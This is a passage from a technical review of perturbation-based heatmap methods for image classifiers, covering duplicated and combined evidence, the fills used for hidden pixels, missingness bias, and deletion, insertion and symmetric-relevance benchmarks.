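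As further support, Gu, Wang and colleagues used TRACE to correct a language model's wrong answers about whether an object was in a photograph. Showing the model only the regions that TRACE had selected corrected 94.4% of 270 errors by Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.0% of 300 errors by LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The best rival method corrected 72.6% and 70.3%, respectively. However, TRACE selected the regions to produce the correct answer, which a user would have to know already. The test shows that a set of regions leading to that answer nearly always exists, but not why the model went wrong.

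Jiao and colleagues also use greedy search to train networks to rely on matching regions before and after a geometric change, such as a mirror flip. On ImageNet, accuracy on the changed photographs improved by 0.55 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, while accuracy on the originals fell by up to 0.30 points. These gains are small, but they are in accuracy, which the search does not optimise.

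A user can also test the order under different conditions from those used to find it, for example by searching with a grey fill and replaying the order with a blur or on a different segmentation. If the curve still rises early, the order probably doesn't depend on one particular set of altered images.

### Requiring connected regions

The greedy score does not keep the chosen regions together, so the top-ranked ones may lie far apart. *Vysvětlitelnost modelů pro zpracování obrazu pomocí lokální selekce vlastností* (Halmazňa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Masaryk University, requires them to form one connected area. Its method links superpixels that share a border into a network, then starts from a promising superpixel and expands only to neighbours. Some versions use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many random continuations before choosing the next step, so they can accept a weak region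 that leads to a strong one.

Halmazňa reports the highest insertion score among the black-box methods compared on ImageNet-S, a set of everyday photographs, and competitive results on tissue images. The thesis argues for connected regions because a tumour is a continuous mass of cells and scattered patches do not make a coherent explanation. However, a network may recognise a continuous tumour from separate clues. If two forks at opposite ends of a table both matter to the prediction, a connected region has to leave one out or include the area between them.

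## Evidence that is duplicated or works only in combination

A heatmap that gives each region one score cannot easily represent evidence that is duplicated or works only in combination. Suppose a photograph shows two forks, and either one is enough for the network to output "fork". Hiding either fork changes nothing, because the other is still visible. Now suppose a network outputs "place setting" only when both a fork and a knife are visible. Hiding either one removes that output entirely.

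### Two regions and two rules

We assume that only the two regions of the photograph, *a* and *b*, affect the output. The OR model outputs 1 if at least one region is visible, and the AND model outputs 1 only if both are. For comparison, a sum model adds 1/2 for each visible region. The calculations for these models, here and below, are original arithmetic, not published results. The lower rows are for region *a*, and those for *b* are identical.

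| | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither region visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one region visible | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Output with both visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop when only *a* is hidden | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average output with *a* visible | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Average output with *a* hidden | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Difference between these averages | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of *a* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

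Sliding a small patch over the image measures how much the output drops when one region is hidden. In the OR model, where either region alone is enough for the full output, both drops are zero and the map is blank, although hiding both regions would remove the whole output. In the AND model, where the output needs both regions, each drop is 1, so the scores add up to 2, twice the effect of hiding both.

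RISE shows each region half the time. In the OR model, which outputs 1 when either *a* or *b* is visible, the output is always 1 when *a* is visible and averages 1/2 when *a* is hidden, because *b* is still visible half the time. In the AND model, which outputs 1 only when both are visible, the output averages 1/2 when *a* is visible and is always 0 when *a* is hidden. Hiding *a* therefore lowers the average output by 1/2 in both models.

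The Shapley value averages what *a* adds over all orders, and *a* comes first in half of them and second in the other half. In the OR model, *a* adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. In the AND model, it adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/2 in both models.

RISE and Shapley values therefore find the duplicated regions that the sliding patch misses. But their maps show the same contrast for all three models, so a reader cannot tell whether the network needs both regions or only one. With two regions, the Shapley value of *a* averages the rise in output when *a* appears alone and the drop when *a* disappears from the full photograph. Either measurement alone would separate the models, but their average is the same for all three. The two-sided score in greedy search adds the same two numbers, so it also gives *a* the same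 gain in all three models.

An unscaled RISE map retains one clue about whether the model is OR or AND. Its scores are average outputs, so background pixels score 3/4 in the OR model and 1/4 in the AND model. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes this difference.

Evidence is harder for RISE to find when the image contains more copies of it. Suppose ten strawberries each fill one mask cell and any one is enough. With hard-edged masks, each strawberry scores 1 and the background scores 0.999. With 8,000 masks, chance differences in how often each pixel is visible add noise of about 0.011, more than ten times the 0.001 difference between strawberry and background. Correcting for those chance differences would help, but the map would still depend on the eight or so masks that hide all ten strawberries.

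### Coarse regions find some duplicates

A patch that covers both regions at once does lower the output of the OR model. In the same row of eight cells, with *a* in cell 3 and *b* in cell 5, a patch three cells wide hides both in only one position. After averaging, cells 3, 4 and 5 each have a heat of 1/3. The larger patch reveals evidence that a smaller one misses, but it gives the empty cell between the regions just as much heat. Blurring the small patch's map would not help, because that map has no heat to spread.

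HiPe, which starts with large squares, has the same difficulty. Suppose *a* and *b* fill two side-by-side 28-pixel cells away from the border, and the network detects a region unless all of it is hidden. In the first round, each of two squares covers both regions and lowers the output by 1. The cells with *a* and *b* get a heat of 2, and the four cells directly above and below them get 1. The threshold is 1, so all six cells pass.

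The squares in the next round are 28 pixels wide, so none of them can hide both regions. HiPe runs 35 queries in this round and 117 in the final one, and none lowers the output. The finished map still has the coarse block from the first round, 56 pixels wide and 84 high.

If *a* and *b* are too far apart for one square to cover, HiPe uses all 1,235 queries and the map is still blank.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this limit with a microwave and an oven whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. They write that RISE would capture such an effect with enough masks, and that Extremal Perturbation would capture any combination by design. The table only partly supports the claim about RISE, because RISE marks both regions but does not show that one could replace the other. Extremal Perturbation, like SEAMS, may show only one of two duplicates.

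Other papers describe the same weakness in hiding one region at a time. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a face, where hiding either an eye or the mouth might barely lower the output, although hiding both lowers it substantially. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of very large images, notes that independent perturbations miss some interactions between regions. For smaller images, it estimates patch scores by sparse regression. Regression can use outputs from many combinations of regions, but it doesn't necessarily distinguish the models' rules. For example, an ordinary least-squares fit of a constant and one number per region gives 1/2 for each region in all three models above.

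Artificial data with a known rule allow a direct test for this problem. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) extend their earlier work with ANDOR, a framework of datasets built from logical rules. In that earlier work, every saliency method they analysed missed some of the information needed for the classification in at least some scenarios. Such datasets remove the need to compare maps with human expectations, but they don't show how often a network trained on photographs follows similar rules.

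### The limit on one score per region

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove a more general limit. They ask how well a set of scores predicts the effect of hiding any group of regions. If α(*i*) is the score of region *i*, the deletion error for a set *S* is

error(*S*) = | *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *S* hidden) − sum of α(*i*) over *i* in *S* |.

In the AND model, hiding *a*, hiding *b* and hiding both each lower the output by 1. To match all three drops, the scores would need to satisfy α(*a*) = 1, α(*b*) = 1 and α(*a*) + α(*b*) = 1, which is impossible. The sliding patch's scores of 1 and 1 are right for each region alone but wrong by 1 for the pair. The Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 are right for the pair but wrong by 1/2 for each region alone. Both sets of scores have a total error of 1, the smallest possible.

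You et al. extend this to AND models with any number of regions. They express the smallest possible total error as a linear program and solve it for 2 to 20 regions. The results fit an exponential curve, but You et al. only conjecture that the error grows exponentially.

All regions play the same role in this model, so no scores do better than equal ones. With an even number *d* of regions, a score of 2/*d* for each is best, and the total error is exactly one less than the number of ways to choose half of the regions.

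| Regions | Possible deletions | Smallest total error | Average error per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 184,755 | 0.18 |

The total error grows exponentially, but only because the number of possible deletions grows even faster, so the average error falls. The theorem shows that no heatmap can predict every deletion in an AND model, but it doesn't show that predictions get worse as the number of regions increases.

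The result also depends on the test. If we start with everything hidden and reveal regions one at a time, the output of an AND model stays at zero until the last region appears. A map of zeros predicts every step except that one, so its total error is only 1. For insertion, You et al. therefore use a model with two combinations that share some regions, for example one whose output gains 1 for a fork with a plate and another 1 for a plate with a knife. They prove a lower bound on the total insertion error for this kind of model too. An OR model is also a problem for insertion, because its insertion errors are the same as the deletion errors of an AND model.

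The proofs hold however a method calculates its scores, so they cover a sliding patch, RISE and Shapley values whenever a reader adds those scores to predict the effect of hiding or revealing several regions. They do not apply when a reader uses the map only to rank regions. RISE's scores are average outputs and were never meant to be added in this way.

### A theorem about Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

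*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit with a different cause. It applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Both properties hold for Shapley values, as calculated by SHAP, and for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the photograph.

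The theorem is about using a feature's score to infer how the output responds to a small change in that feature. Suppose a model's input is a single pixel with a brightness of 0.5, and the baseline is black. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal *f*(0.5) − *f*(0). One model's output might rise from 0 to 0.6 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then stay flat. Another's might rise steadily from 0, reach 0.6 at a brightness of 0.5, and keep rising. The pixel scores 0.6 in both, but brightening it slightly changes the output only in the second model.

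Bilodeau and colleagues show that any sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, contains pairs like this. A rule based only on the score therefore cannot guarantee better results than random guessing. Their proof uses models that add up the effects of separate features, so the problem arises even without the interactions in the OR and AND models.

The theorem does not cover plain occlusion or RISE, because neither is complete. It also assumes that features can change gradually. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a region that is either visible or hidden has only two. Bilodeau and colleagues also list RISE and Meaningful Perturbation among the methods that still lack a theory of when they are reliable. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy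 a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a broader claim than the theorem proves.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether a single pixel's score predicted the effect of changing that pixel, using trained networks and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing, but so did plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. The experiments didn't include RISE or sliding patches, which hide regions much larger than a single pixel.

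### Reporting several sufficient regions

One way around these limits is to replace the single map with a list of explanations. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides a photograph into 7 × 7 patches and looks for minimal sufficient explanations, which are sets of patches, with none unnecessary, that keep the network's confidence high when everything else is hidden or heavily blurred. The list would have separate entries for *a* and *b* in the OR model, and one entry containing both in the AND model.

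The method finds these sets with beam search, which works like greedy search but keeps several promising sets at each step instead of one. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports results for 5,000 ImageNet photographs, where each set had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one explanation when two explanations could share one patch. The shared patch may be essential to both, so some of these may not be pure OR cases. The search may also miss some sets. Even so, the result suggests that duplicated evidence is common enough to matter when reading a heatmap.

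*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) extends the approach by searching over superpixels instead of square patches. Chockler and colleagues also extended it, and report that their tool MultEX found more explanations than existing methods on three models and three datasets.

A sufficient set may stop being sufficient when more of the photograph is visible. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which part of a photograph is enough for the label "ladybug", but revealing 20 more pixels changes the label to a young newt. The paper therefore also defines necessary explanations, whose removal changes the label, and complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary.

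Listing both the sufficient and the necessary sets would distinguish the OR model from the AND model. In the OR model, either region is sufficient, and only hiding both changes the output. In the AND model, the output requires both regions, so hiding either one removes it. A complete explanation contains both regions in either model, so on its own, like the Shapley value, it can't distinguish the two.

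### Scoring groups or asking a narrower question

You et al. instead give scores to groups of regions. In the AND model, a single group containing *a* and *b* with a score of 1 predicts every deletion and insertion exactly. In the OR model, *a* and *b* each get 1, and the pair gets −1 because the two are duplicates. You et al. prove that group scores can reach zero error for any polynomial model, with at most one group for each combination of features in the model. But the number of combinations can be large, and the OR model with ten strawberries needs 1,023 groups.

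Their own method limits this number by changing the model. It learns to select up to 20 groups of patches for each photograph, runs an existing network on each group separately, and uses the weighted sum of the outputs as the new prediction. The group scores therefore describe exactly how the new model reaches its output, but they do not explain the original network's prediction for the whole photograph.

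To study an existing network, a user can test pairs of regions and calculate

pair score = drop with *a* hidden + drop with *b* hidden − drop with both hidden.

This gives −1 in the OR model, 1 in the AND model and 0 in the sum model. Testing every pair of 49 patches takes 1,176 queries, about as many as a full HiPe search. Testing pairs still misses evidence that appears three times, because hiding any two copies leaves the third visible.

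Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model directly. In one example, they ask whether a 5% change in pixel values can change the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output cannot change too steeply. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time when ten pixels may change together, whereas their formula gives only five queries for a single pixel.

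Questions about whole regions can take even fewer queries. If a user already suspects that two forks are duplicates, four queries give the output with neither fork visible, only the first, only the second, and both, while the rest of the photograph stays in place. These outputs show whether one fork is enough in that setting, although they may change with the fill used to hide the forks.

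## What replaces the hidden pixels

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the whole image. Every pixel in the input must have a value, and no value means "nothing here". An occlusion method therefore has to replace the evidence it removes with a fill, and the score combines the effects of both changes. Suppose a grey square over bare tablecloth lowers the probability of "fork" from 0.80 to 0.74 (an invented number). If the tablecloth contains no evidence for a fork, the drop of 0.06 comes from the square itself. Some of the 0.55 drop over the fork may also come from the square, but we can't simply subtract 0.06, because a square's effect depends on what surrounds it.

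### What each fill adds

Filling the hidden region with a flat colour adds that colour and straight edges to the image. Papers often call this fill "zero", which means black in a raw image but average grey if the software has already standardised the pixel values, as in HiPe's tests. If the object already has the fill's colour, as with a grey patch on a grey obelisk, hiding it changes little and its score comes out too low. The colour can also suggest a different class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) reports that when the labelled objects in ImageNet photographs were blacked out, a ResNet-50 frequently mistook the prairie grouse for a black grouse. A heatmap made with this fill would exaggerate the bird's importance, because the black colour itself causes part of the drop in the prairie grouse score.

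A blur adds less contrast but leaves coarse shapes and colours. If the network can use these, its score drops only slightly, so the heatmap gives more weight to fine detail than to large, simple shapes. Blurring a clear sky barely changes it, so the sky scores close to zero whether or not the network relies on it.

Filling the hidden pixels with noise removes the shapes but adds texture. Formby and colleagues match their noise to the photograph's own mean and standard deviation, which preserves its overall brightness and contrast. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, while those in the noise are unrelated, so the fill looks grainy. They train their classifier on images with this noise, so it can learn to ignore the grain. A network trained only on ordinary photographs may respond to the grain, and the heatmap will include that response.

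Generated content comes from an inpainter, a second network that fills gaps with plausible detail. It avoids most visible seams, but Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that it may paint a hidden dog's snout back in, and the snout would then score too low. Results also depend on what the inpainter can draw. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) found that an inpainter made LIME more robust on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, which are roughly the kinds of picture its inpainter handles well.

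HiPe fills each hidden square with the square's mean colour. Cooper and colleagues report that this improved results on the pointing game by around 1% over a zero fill or a Gaussian blur. They call the gain marginal and give no margin of error. The local mean usually contrasts less with its surroundings than a fixed grey does, but it keeps some information about what it hides, since a red apple becomes a reddish square.

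### FIDO: learning which pixels to drop

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, combined an inpainter with a search for the best mask. Their method, FIDO, is short for "fill in the dropout region", where dropout means removing pixels at random. It works like this:

1. Give each cell of a 56 × 56 grid a probability of staying visible, starting at 0.5, and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.
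2. Use these probabilities to draw a batch of random masks, in which every pixel is either fully visible or fully hidden.
3. Fill the hidden pixels with content generated from the visible ones.
4. Run the classifier on the filled images.
5. Adjust the probabilities to improve the objective, and repeat for 300 batches.

The final probabilities are the heatmap. Processing one photograph takes about a minute. An on-off choice has no gradient, so step 5 uses a smooth approximation.

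The main version looks for a small region that preserves the class, as in Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game. It minimises the average, over the random masks, of

λ · (number of visible pixels) − log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ),

where *p* is the class probability for the filled image and λ is 0.001. A total-variation penalty is added to this. (The paper's printed formula charges for hidden pixels instead, which would make the intact photograph an excellent solution.) Chang and colleagues also tried the deletion game, but its maps had more artefacts. They suspect that lowering one class is too easy, because any pattern that raises one of the other 999 classes will do it.

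They compared six fills on localisation error and the Saliency Metric, using ResNet and all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. For both measures, they drew the smallest box around all pixels with a probability above 0.5. Localisation error is the share of photographs in which this box overlaps too little with the labelled one. For the Saliency Metric, they cropped each photograph to the box, enlarged the crop and ran ResNet on it. The score is lower when the box is small and ResNet still gives the correct class a high probability. Lower scores are better on both measures.

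| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the training images | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Mean of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Simpler inpainter (VAE) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Stronger inpainter (CA-GAN) | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| No heatmap, box in the centre | 46.9% | 0.414 |

Maps made with the average colour, blur or random colours tended to have more stray marks outside the object. Chang and colleagues suggest that these fills trigger the network's edge filters. The three fills based on the surrounding pixels gave more focused maps. The stronger inpainter had the best Saliency Metric but the worst localisation error, probably because its maps often marked only a few compact details, which produced boxes much smaller than the labelled ones. The mean of nearby pixels had the lowest localisation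 error, but it beat a box in the centre by only 0.2 percentage points.

Neither test measures fidelity directly. The first relies on human labels, and the crop in the second includes unmarked pixels. The maps also depend partly on the inpainter. If the inpainter can paint a convincing head from a visible beak, the map attributes the evidence from the painted head to the beak.

A better fill reduced the need for smoothing. Without a total-variation penalty, the average-colour fill needed a coarser grid than the stronger inpainter did to avoid artefacts. Even the inpainter left small marks outside the object on fine grids, so Chang and colleagues kept both the 56 × 56 grid and a mild penalty. A strong penalty also removed real signal. Some of the smoothness in an optimised heatmap therefore compensates for the fill and does not reflect how the network's evidence is arranged.

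*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that generative fills regularise explanations too strongly. It keeps FIDO's search but replaces the inpainter with knockoffs, synthetic values designed to imitate the statistical relationships among the original pixels.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how blacked-out regions push a network towards particular wrong classes, an effect they call missingness bias. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed the patches step by step. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

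With half of the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Scattered black squares resemble a crossword. In one example, the network labelled a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. Once a quarter of the photograph was black, its new labels were mostly unrelated to its original ones. ViT-S usually kept its label or changed to a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

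A model's accuracy can depend more on how the blacked-out patches are arranged than on what they hide. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests, ResNet-50's accuracy averaged 18% across all amounts of blacking out when the patches were chosen at random, and 34% when the most important patches were blacked out first, because those tend to be close together and look less like a maze.

Jain and colleagues found similar bias when they filled the hidden pixels with the average colour, one random colour per photograph or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it, and they could still roughly recognise the class in a fully blurred photograph. Very large patches also reduced the bias. Methods that hide many small pieces at once are therefore probably the most prone to it, while a single sliding square makes the photograph look much less like a crossword.

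LIME, one of the exposed methods, hides random patches, fits a linear model to the outputs and uses each patch's weight as its score. Jain and colleagues ran it with 1,000 queries per photograph and eight fill colours, including black, white and pure red. They compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the overlap was barely better than chance, which is about two shared patches for two sets of 20. Pure red is an unusual fill, so the results for two ordinary greys would probably overlap more. But each comparison used the same network and photograph, so the differences came from the colour and from LIME's random sampling.

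Balasubramanian and Feizi give an example using a photograph of a cat and a dog. When the hidden pixels were filled with black or grey, LIME marked parts of the cat as evidence for "Bernese mountain dog" and parts of the dog as evidence against it.

Training a network on images with missing patches reduces the bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, its predictions changed much less when patches were hidden. But the heatmap then explains the retrained network, which may use different evidence from the original.

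### Dropping tokens instead of painting over them

A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its layers combine information from all the tokens and accept any number of them. To hide a region, Jain and colleagues create the tokens as usual, delete those for the hidden patches and pass on the rest with their original positions. This method needs no fill, so LIME's explanations cannot vary with the fill's colour.

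Software can get the same result without changing the number of tokens. In each layer, a token takes a weighted average of information from the others, with weights

*w*(*j*) = exp(*a*(*j*)) / sum over *k* of exp(*a*(*k*)),

where *a*(*j*) is the attention score for token *j*. *Cloak* (2026), a paper on robot control, sets this score to minus infinity for hidden patches in every layer. Their weights become zero and the others grow to fill the gap. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, hiding the third changes the first two to 0.625 and 0.375.

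Only whole patches can be dropped, so a mask that cuts through a patch has to be rounded. Jain and colleagues drop a patch if any part of it should be hidden, which removes some extra evidence. *Cloak* drops it only if more than half should be hidden, which can leave some evidence visible.

The point in the network where tokens are dropped also matters. *DD-CAM* (2026) drops them just before the last block of layers, which saves computation because the earlier results can be reused. But the earlier layers have already mixed information between patches, so a hidden fork may still influence the tokens around it. The resulting map shows which positions the last block uses, and these may differ from the parts of the photograph that mattered.

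*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that tokens can be discarded without causing missingness bias, which is probably too strong. The remaining tokens still carry their positions, so the shape of the removed region is in principle still available to the network. Some of the reduction in bias also comes from the transformer architecture. Jain and colleagues found that ViT-S had much less bias than ResNet-50 even with black patches, and that dropping tokens reduced it further.

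Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that transformers can still be biased on medical images. In one brain scan, blacking out irrelevant areas changed a transformer's label from "tumor" to "healthy" even though the tumor was still visible. Their correction, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores *z* with a linear formula, *Wz* + *b*. They fit *W* and *b* so that the adjusted prediction for a partly hidden image matches the original prediction for the full one. They report that this often reduced bias more than retraining or masking attention did.

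Sridhar and colleagues measure bias by how much hiding random parts of the image changes the overall frequency of each predicted class, which counts some correct behaviour as bias. If the black patches cover the tumour, the network should predict "healthy" more often. MCal's training has the same weakness, because its target is still "tumor" when the tumour is hidden. With 1,000 classes, MCal's formula has 1,001,000 parameters, so it can easily overfit.

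A network that handles missing patches well can be harder to explain. *ShapBPT* (2026) tested several methods on SwinViT, another vision transformer, and found that all except its own gave more ambiguous maps, which assigned considerable importance to the background. If hiding a region barely changes the output, small effects from the fill can outweigh the effect of the missing evidence.

Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking does something similar for convolutional networks, carrying the mask through the network and removing the hidden area again at each layer. When patches were removed at random, ResNet-50's average accuracy was 58% with layer masking, 18% with black fill and 24% with grey fill. LIME's top 20 patches also overlapped more with the labelled objects, although that shows only that the maps were more plausible. Both layer masking and token dropping need access to the network's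 internals, so the explanation is no longer black-box.

### Hard and soft edges

A mask with a hard edge can create a contour that was not in the photograph. Balasubramanian and Feizi saw unusually strong activity in ResNet-50 along the border of a hidden square, and suggest that the sudden change to zero triggered the network's edge filters. A mask that follows an object closely also leaves a silhouette, such as a hole shaped like sunglasses.

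To test whether the network uses this outline, they hid objects with masks that matched their shapes exactly, then cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner. This kept the masked area the same but removed the object's shape. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy with the intact mask held up much better under a black or grey fill than under layer masking, which suggests that the network was using the outline. A heatmap made with intact black or grey masks would therefore understate the importance of the sunglasses.

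A soft edge avoids the sudden change but leaves evidence partly visible. Where the mask value is 0.5, a bright fork on a dark cloth keeps half of its contrast, and the network may still recognise it. When RISE hides one grid cell and leaves its neighbours visible, only about 28 of the cell's roughly 1,340 pixels are at least 90% hidden. A soft mask must therefore cover some of the tablecloth to hide the whole fork, as the blurred masks in Meaningful Perturbation do.

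A fill that matches the surroundings can also make a hard edge less visible, which weakens the false contour. Layer masking does this by extending the colours at the border a short way into the hole. A soft mask is hard to combine with token dropping or an inpainter, because both require each part to be either fully visible or fully hidden. Chang and colleagues tried adding their stronger inpainter to Meaningful Perturbation by converting its soft mask to an on-off one, but the maps varied greatly with the cut-off used.

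### Missing pixels or different content

Dropping tokens tests how the network behaves without certain pixels, while inpainting tests how it behaves when other plausible content replaces them. Sarpong and Commey make a related distinction between replacing features with reference values regardless of context and averaging over values that fit the visible features. The two approaches agree only if the features are independent, which the pixels of a photograph are not.

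Suppose we hide the fork beside a plate. With no fork, the output falls from 0.80 to 0.25, so the fork scores 0.55, as before. An inpainter that has learned how tables usually look might paint another fork 60% of the time and bare tablecloth the rest of the time. If a painted fork works as well as the original, the average output is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.58, and the fork scores 0.22. The network relies on the fork just as much in both cases, but the second score is lower because the plate makes the inpainter likely to paint another fork.

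If the goal is to test whether the network uses a fork in an image, the inpainter should not redraw the fork after it is removed. For a smudge on a biopsy slide, it may be more useful to test whether the diagnosis would change if the tissue were clean. Plausible tissue is then a better fill than a grey square, provided the inpainter doesn't generate another smudge.

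## Why insertion, deletion and retraining tests disagree

Deletion and insertion tests also replace pixels and query the network, so the fill affects the tests as well as the heatmaps. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared three methods that use the network's internals: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. They ranked the methods using two fills and two orders of removing regions. One fill pastes in pieces of a random training photograph, and the other generates content with a diffusion model.

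| Place | Pasted pieces, most important first | Pasted pieces, least important first | Generated content, most important first | Generated content, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Plain gradients | Plain gradients | LRP |
| 3 | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradients |

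LRP beats plain gradients in every setup, but Integrated Gradients ranks first in two and last in two, so someone who wanted to promote Integrated Gradients could choose a setup that favors it.

The deletion test removes the most important regions first. Removing the least important regions first keeps the highest-scored ones until the end, so reading that curve backwards gives an insertion test, where a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant fill for deletion and a blur for insertion, so their two scores differ in the fill as well as the order.

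### Scoring the fill

Blücher and colleagues measure how a fill affects a network's predictions by hiding regions of a photograph in random order. After each step, they record the probability the network assigns to the class it gave the intact photograph. The average area under the resulting curve is the reference-out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS. They track the original class because a network can be very confident in a wrong label for a damaged photograph, such as "crossword puzzle" for a flatworm.

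A high R-OMS means the network keeps its original prediction even when much of the photograph is hidden, which Blücher and colleagues take as a sign of a reliable fill. Generated content scored highest. Pasted pieces of training photographs scored poorly because, although each piece looks natural, they don't match the rest of the picture. Results for a flat colour depended on the network: one ResNet50 soon stopped predicting the original class, while another with the same architecture but more elaborate training still recognised heavily covered photographs. The fill affected R-OMS more than the number of regions, the network or the shape of the regions did.

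R-OMS has a weakness as a measure of reliability, because the output stays high both when the network handles missing evidence well and when the fill puts the evidence back. An inpainter that always redraws the fork would get an excellent R-OMS, but a deletion test using that inpainter could not show that the fork matters.

R-OMS helps explain why the two removal orders disagree. A random heatmap has an average deletion score equal to R-OMS. Since the area must lie between 0 and 1, a good heatmap can beat a random one by at most R-OMS when the most important regions are removed first, and by at most 1 − R-OMS when the least important are removed first. Suppose a black fill disrupts the network's prediction after a few patches, wherever they are, and R-OMS is 0.10. Even a perfect heatmap can then beat a random one by only 0.10 in the deletion test, so small chance differences can decide how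 heatmaps rank.

The experiments fit this account. As R-OMS rose, the methods' curves moved further apart in the deletion test (a correlation of 0.88) and closer together in the reverse test (−0.92).

### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two orders into the symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = area with the least important regions removed first − area with the most important removed first.

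The next table adds the reverse order to the first deletion example, in which heatmap A ranked the fork first and heatmap B ranked the plate first. All outputs are invented.

| Pixels removed | A, most important first | A, least important first | B, most important first | B, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
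| 60% | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Area | 0.195 | 0.681 | 0.425 | 0.471 |

Heatmap A has an SRG of 0.681 − 0.195 = 0.486. Heatmap B has an SRG of only 0.046, little better than a random order, which averages zero. If R-OMS is 0.45 here, A beats chance by 0.45 − 0.195 = 0.255 in one direction and by 0.681 − 0.45 = 0.231 in the other. These gains add up to the same 0.486 because R-OMS is added in one and subtracted in the other.

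*Poly-CAM* (2022) had already proposed the same subtraction, insertion minus deletion, as a combined score. Blücher and colleagues added the explanation in terms of R-OMS and tested whether the combination gives steadier rankings. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and 40 setups, which combined five fills, four numbers of regions and two networks. Deletion alone produced 17 rankings of the methods and the reverse order produced 23. SRG produced 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the setups was 0.0005 with SRG and more than 0.01 with either direction alone.

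These are large improvements, but the cancellation removes only the random baseline. Both curves still come from filled images, so SRG may change with a different fill. The highest possible SRG also depends on the photograph. If five regions each contribute 0.16 to the output, every removal order gives the same straight line, and even an accurate heatmap has an SRG of zero. SRG can therefore be used to compare heatmaps of the same photograph, but a low average across photographs may mean only that the evidence is spread out.

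Blücher and colleagues also used SRG to compare methods that hide regions with methods that use gradients. They divided each photograph into 25 regions and filled the hidden ones from the surrounding pixels. Shapley values, which average over many combinations of hidden regions, scored 0.47, clearly better than the 0.33 for hiding each region alone. LRP scored 0.35. Plain gradients scored 0.25, as did revealing each region alone in an otherwise hidden photograph.

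Part of that lead came from using the same fill for the explanation and the test. Shapley values calculated with a flat average colour scored 0.40, still better than the other methods. The comparison used only 25 regions, each about 45 pixels wide on a 224-pixel photograph, so it does not test finer detail.

### A wider range of methods and fills

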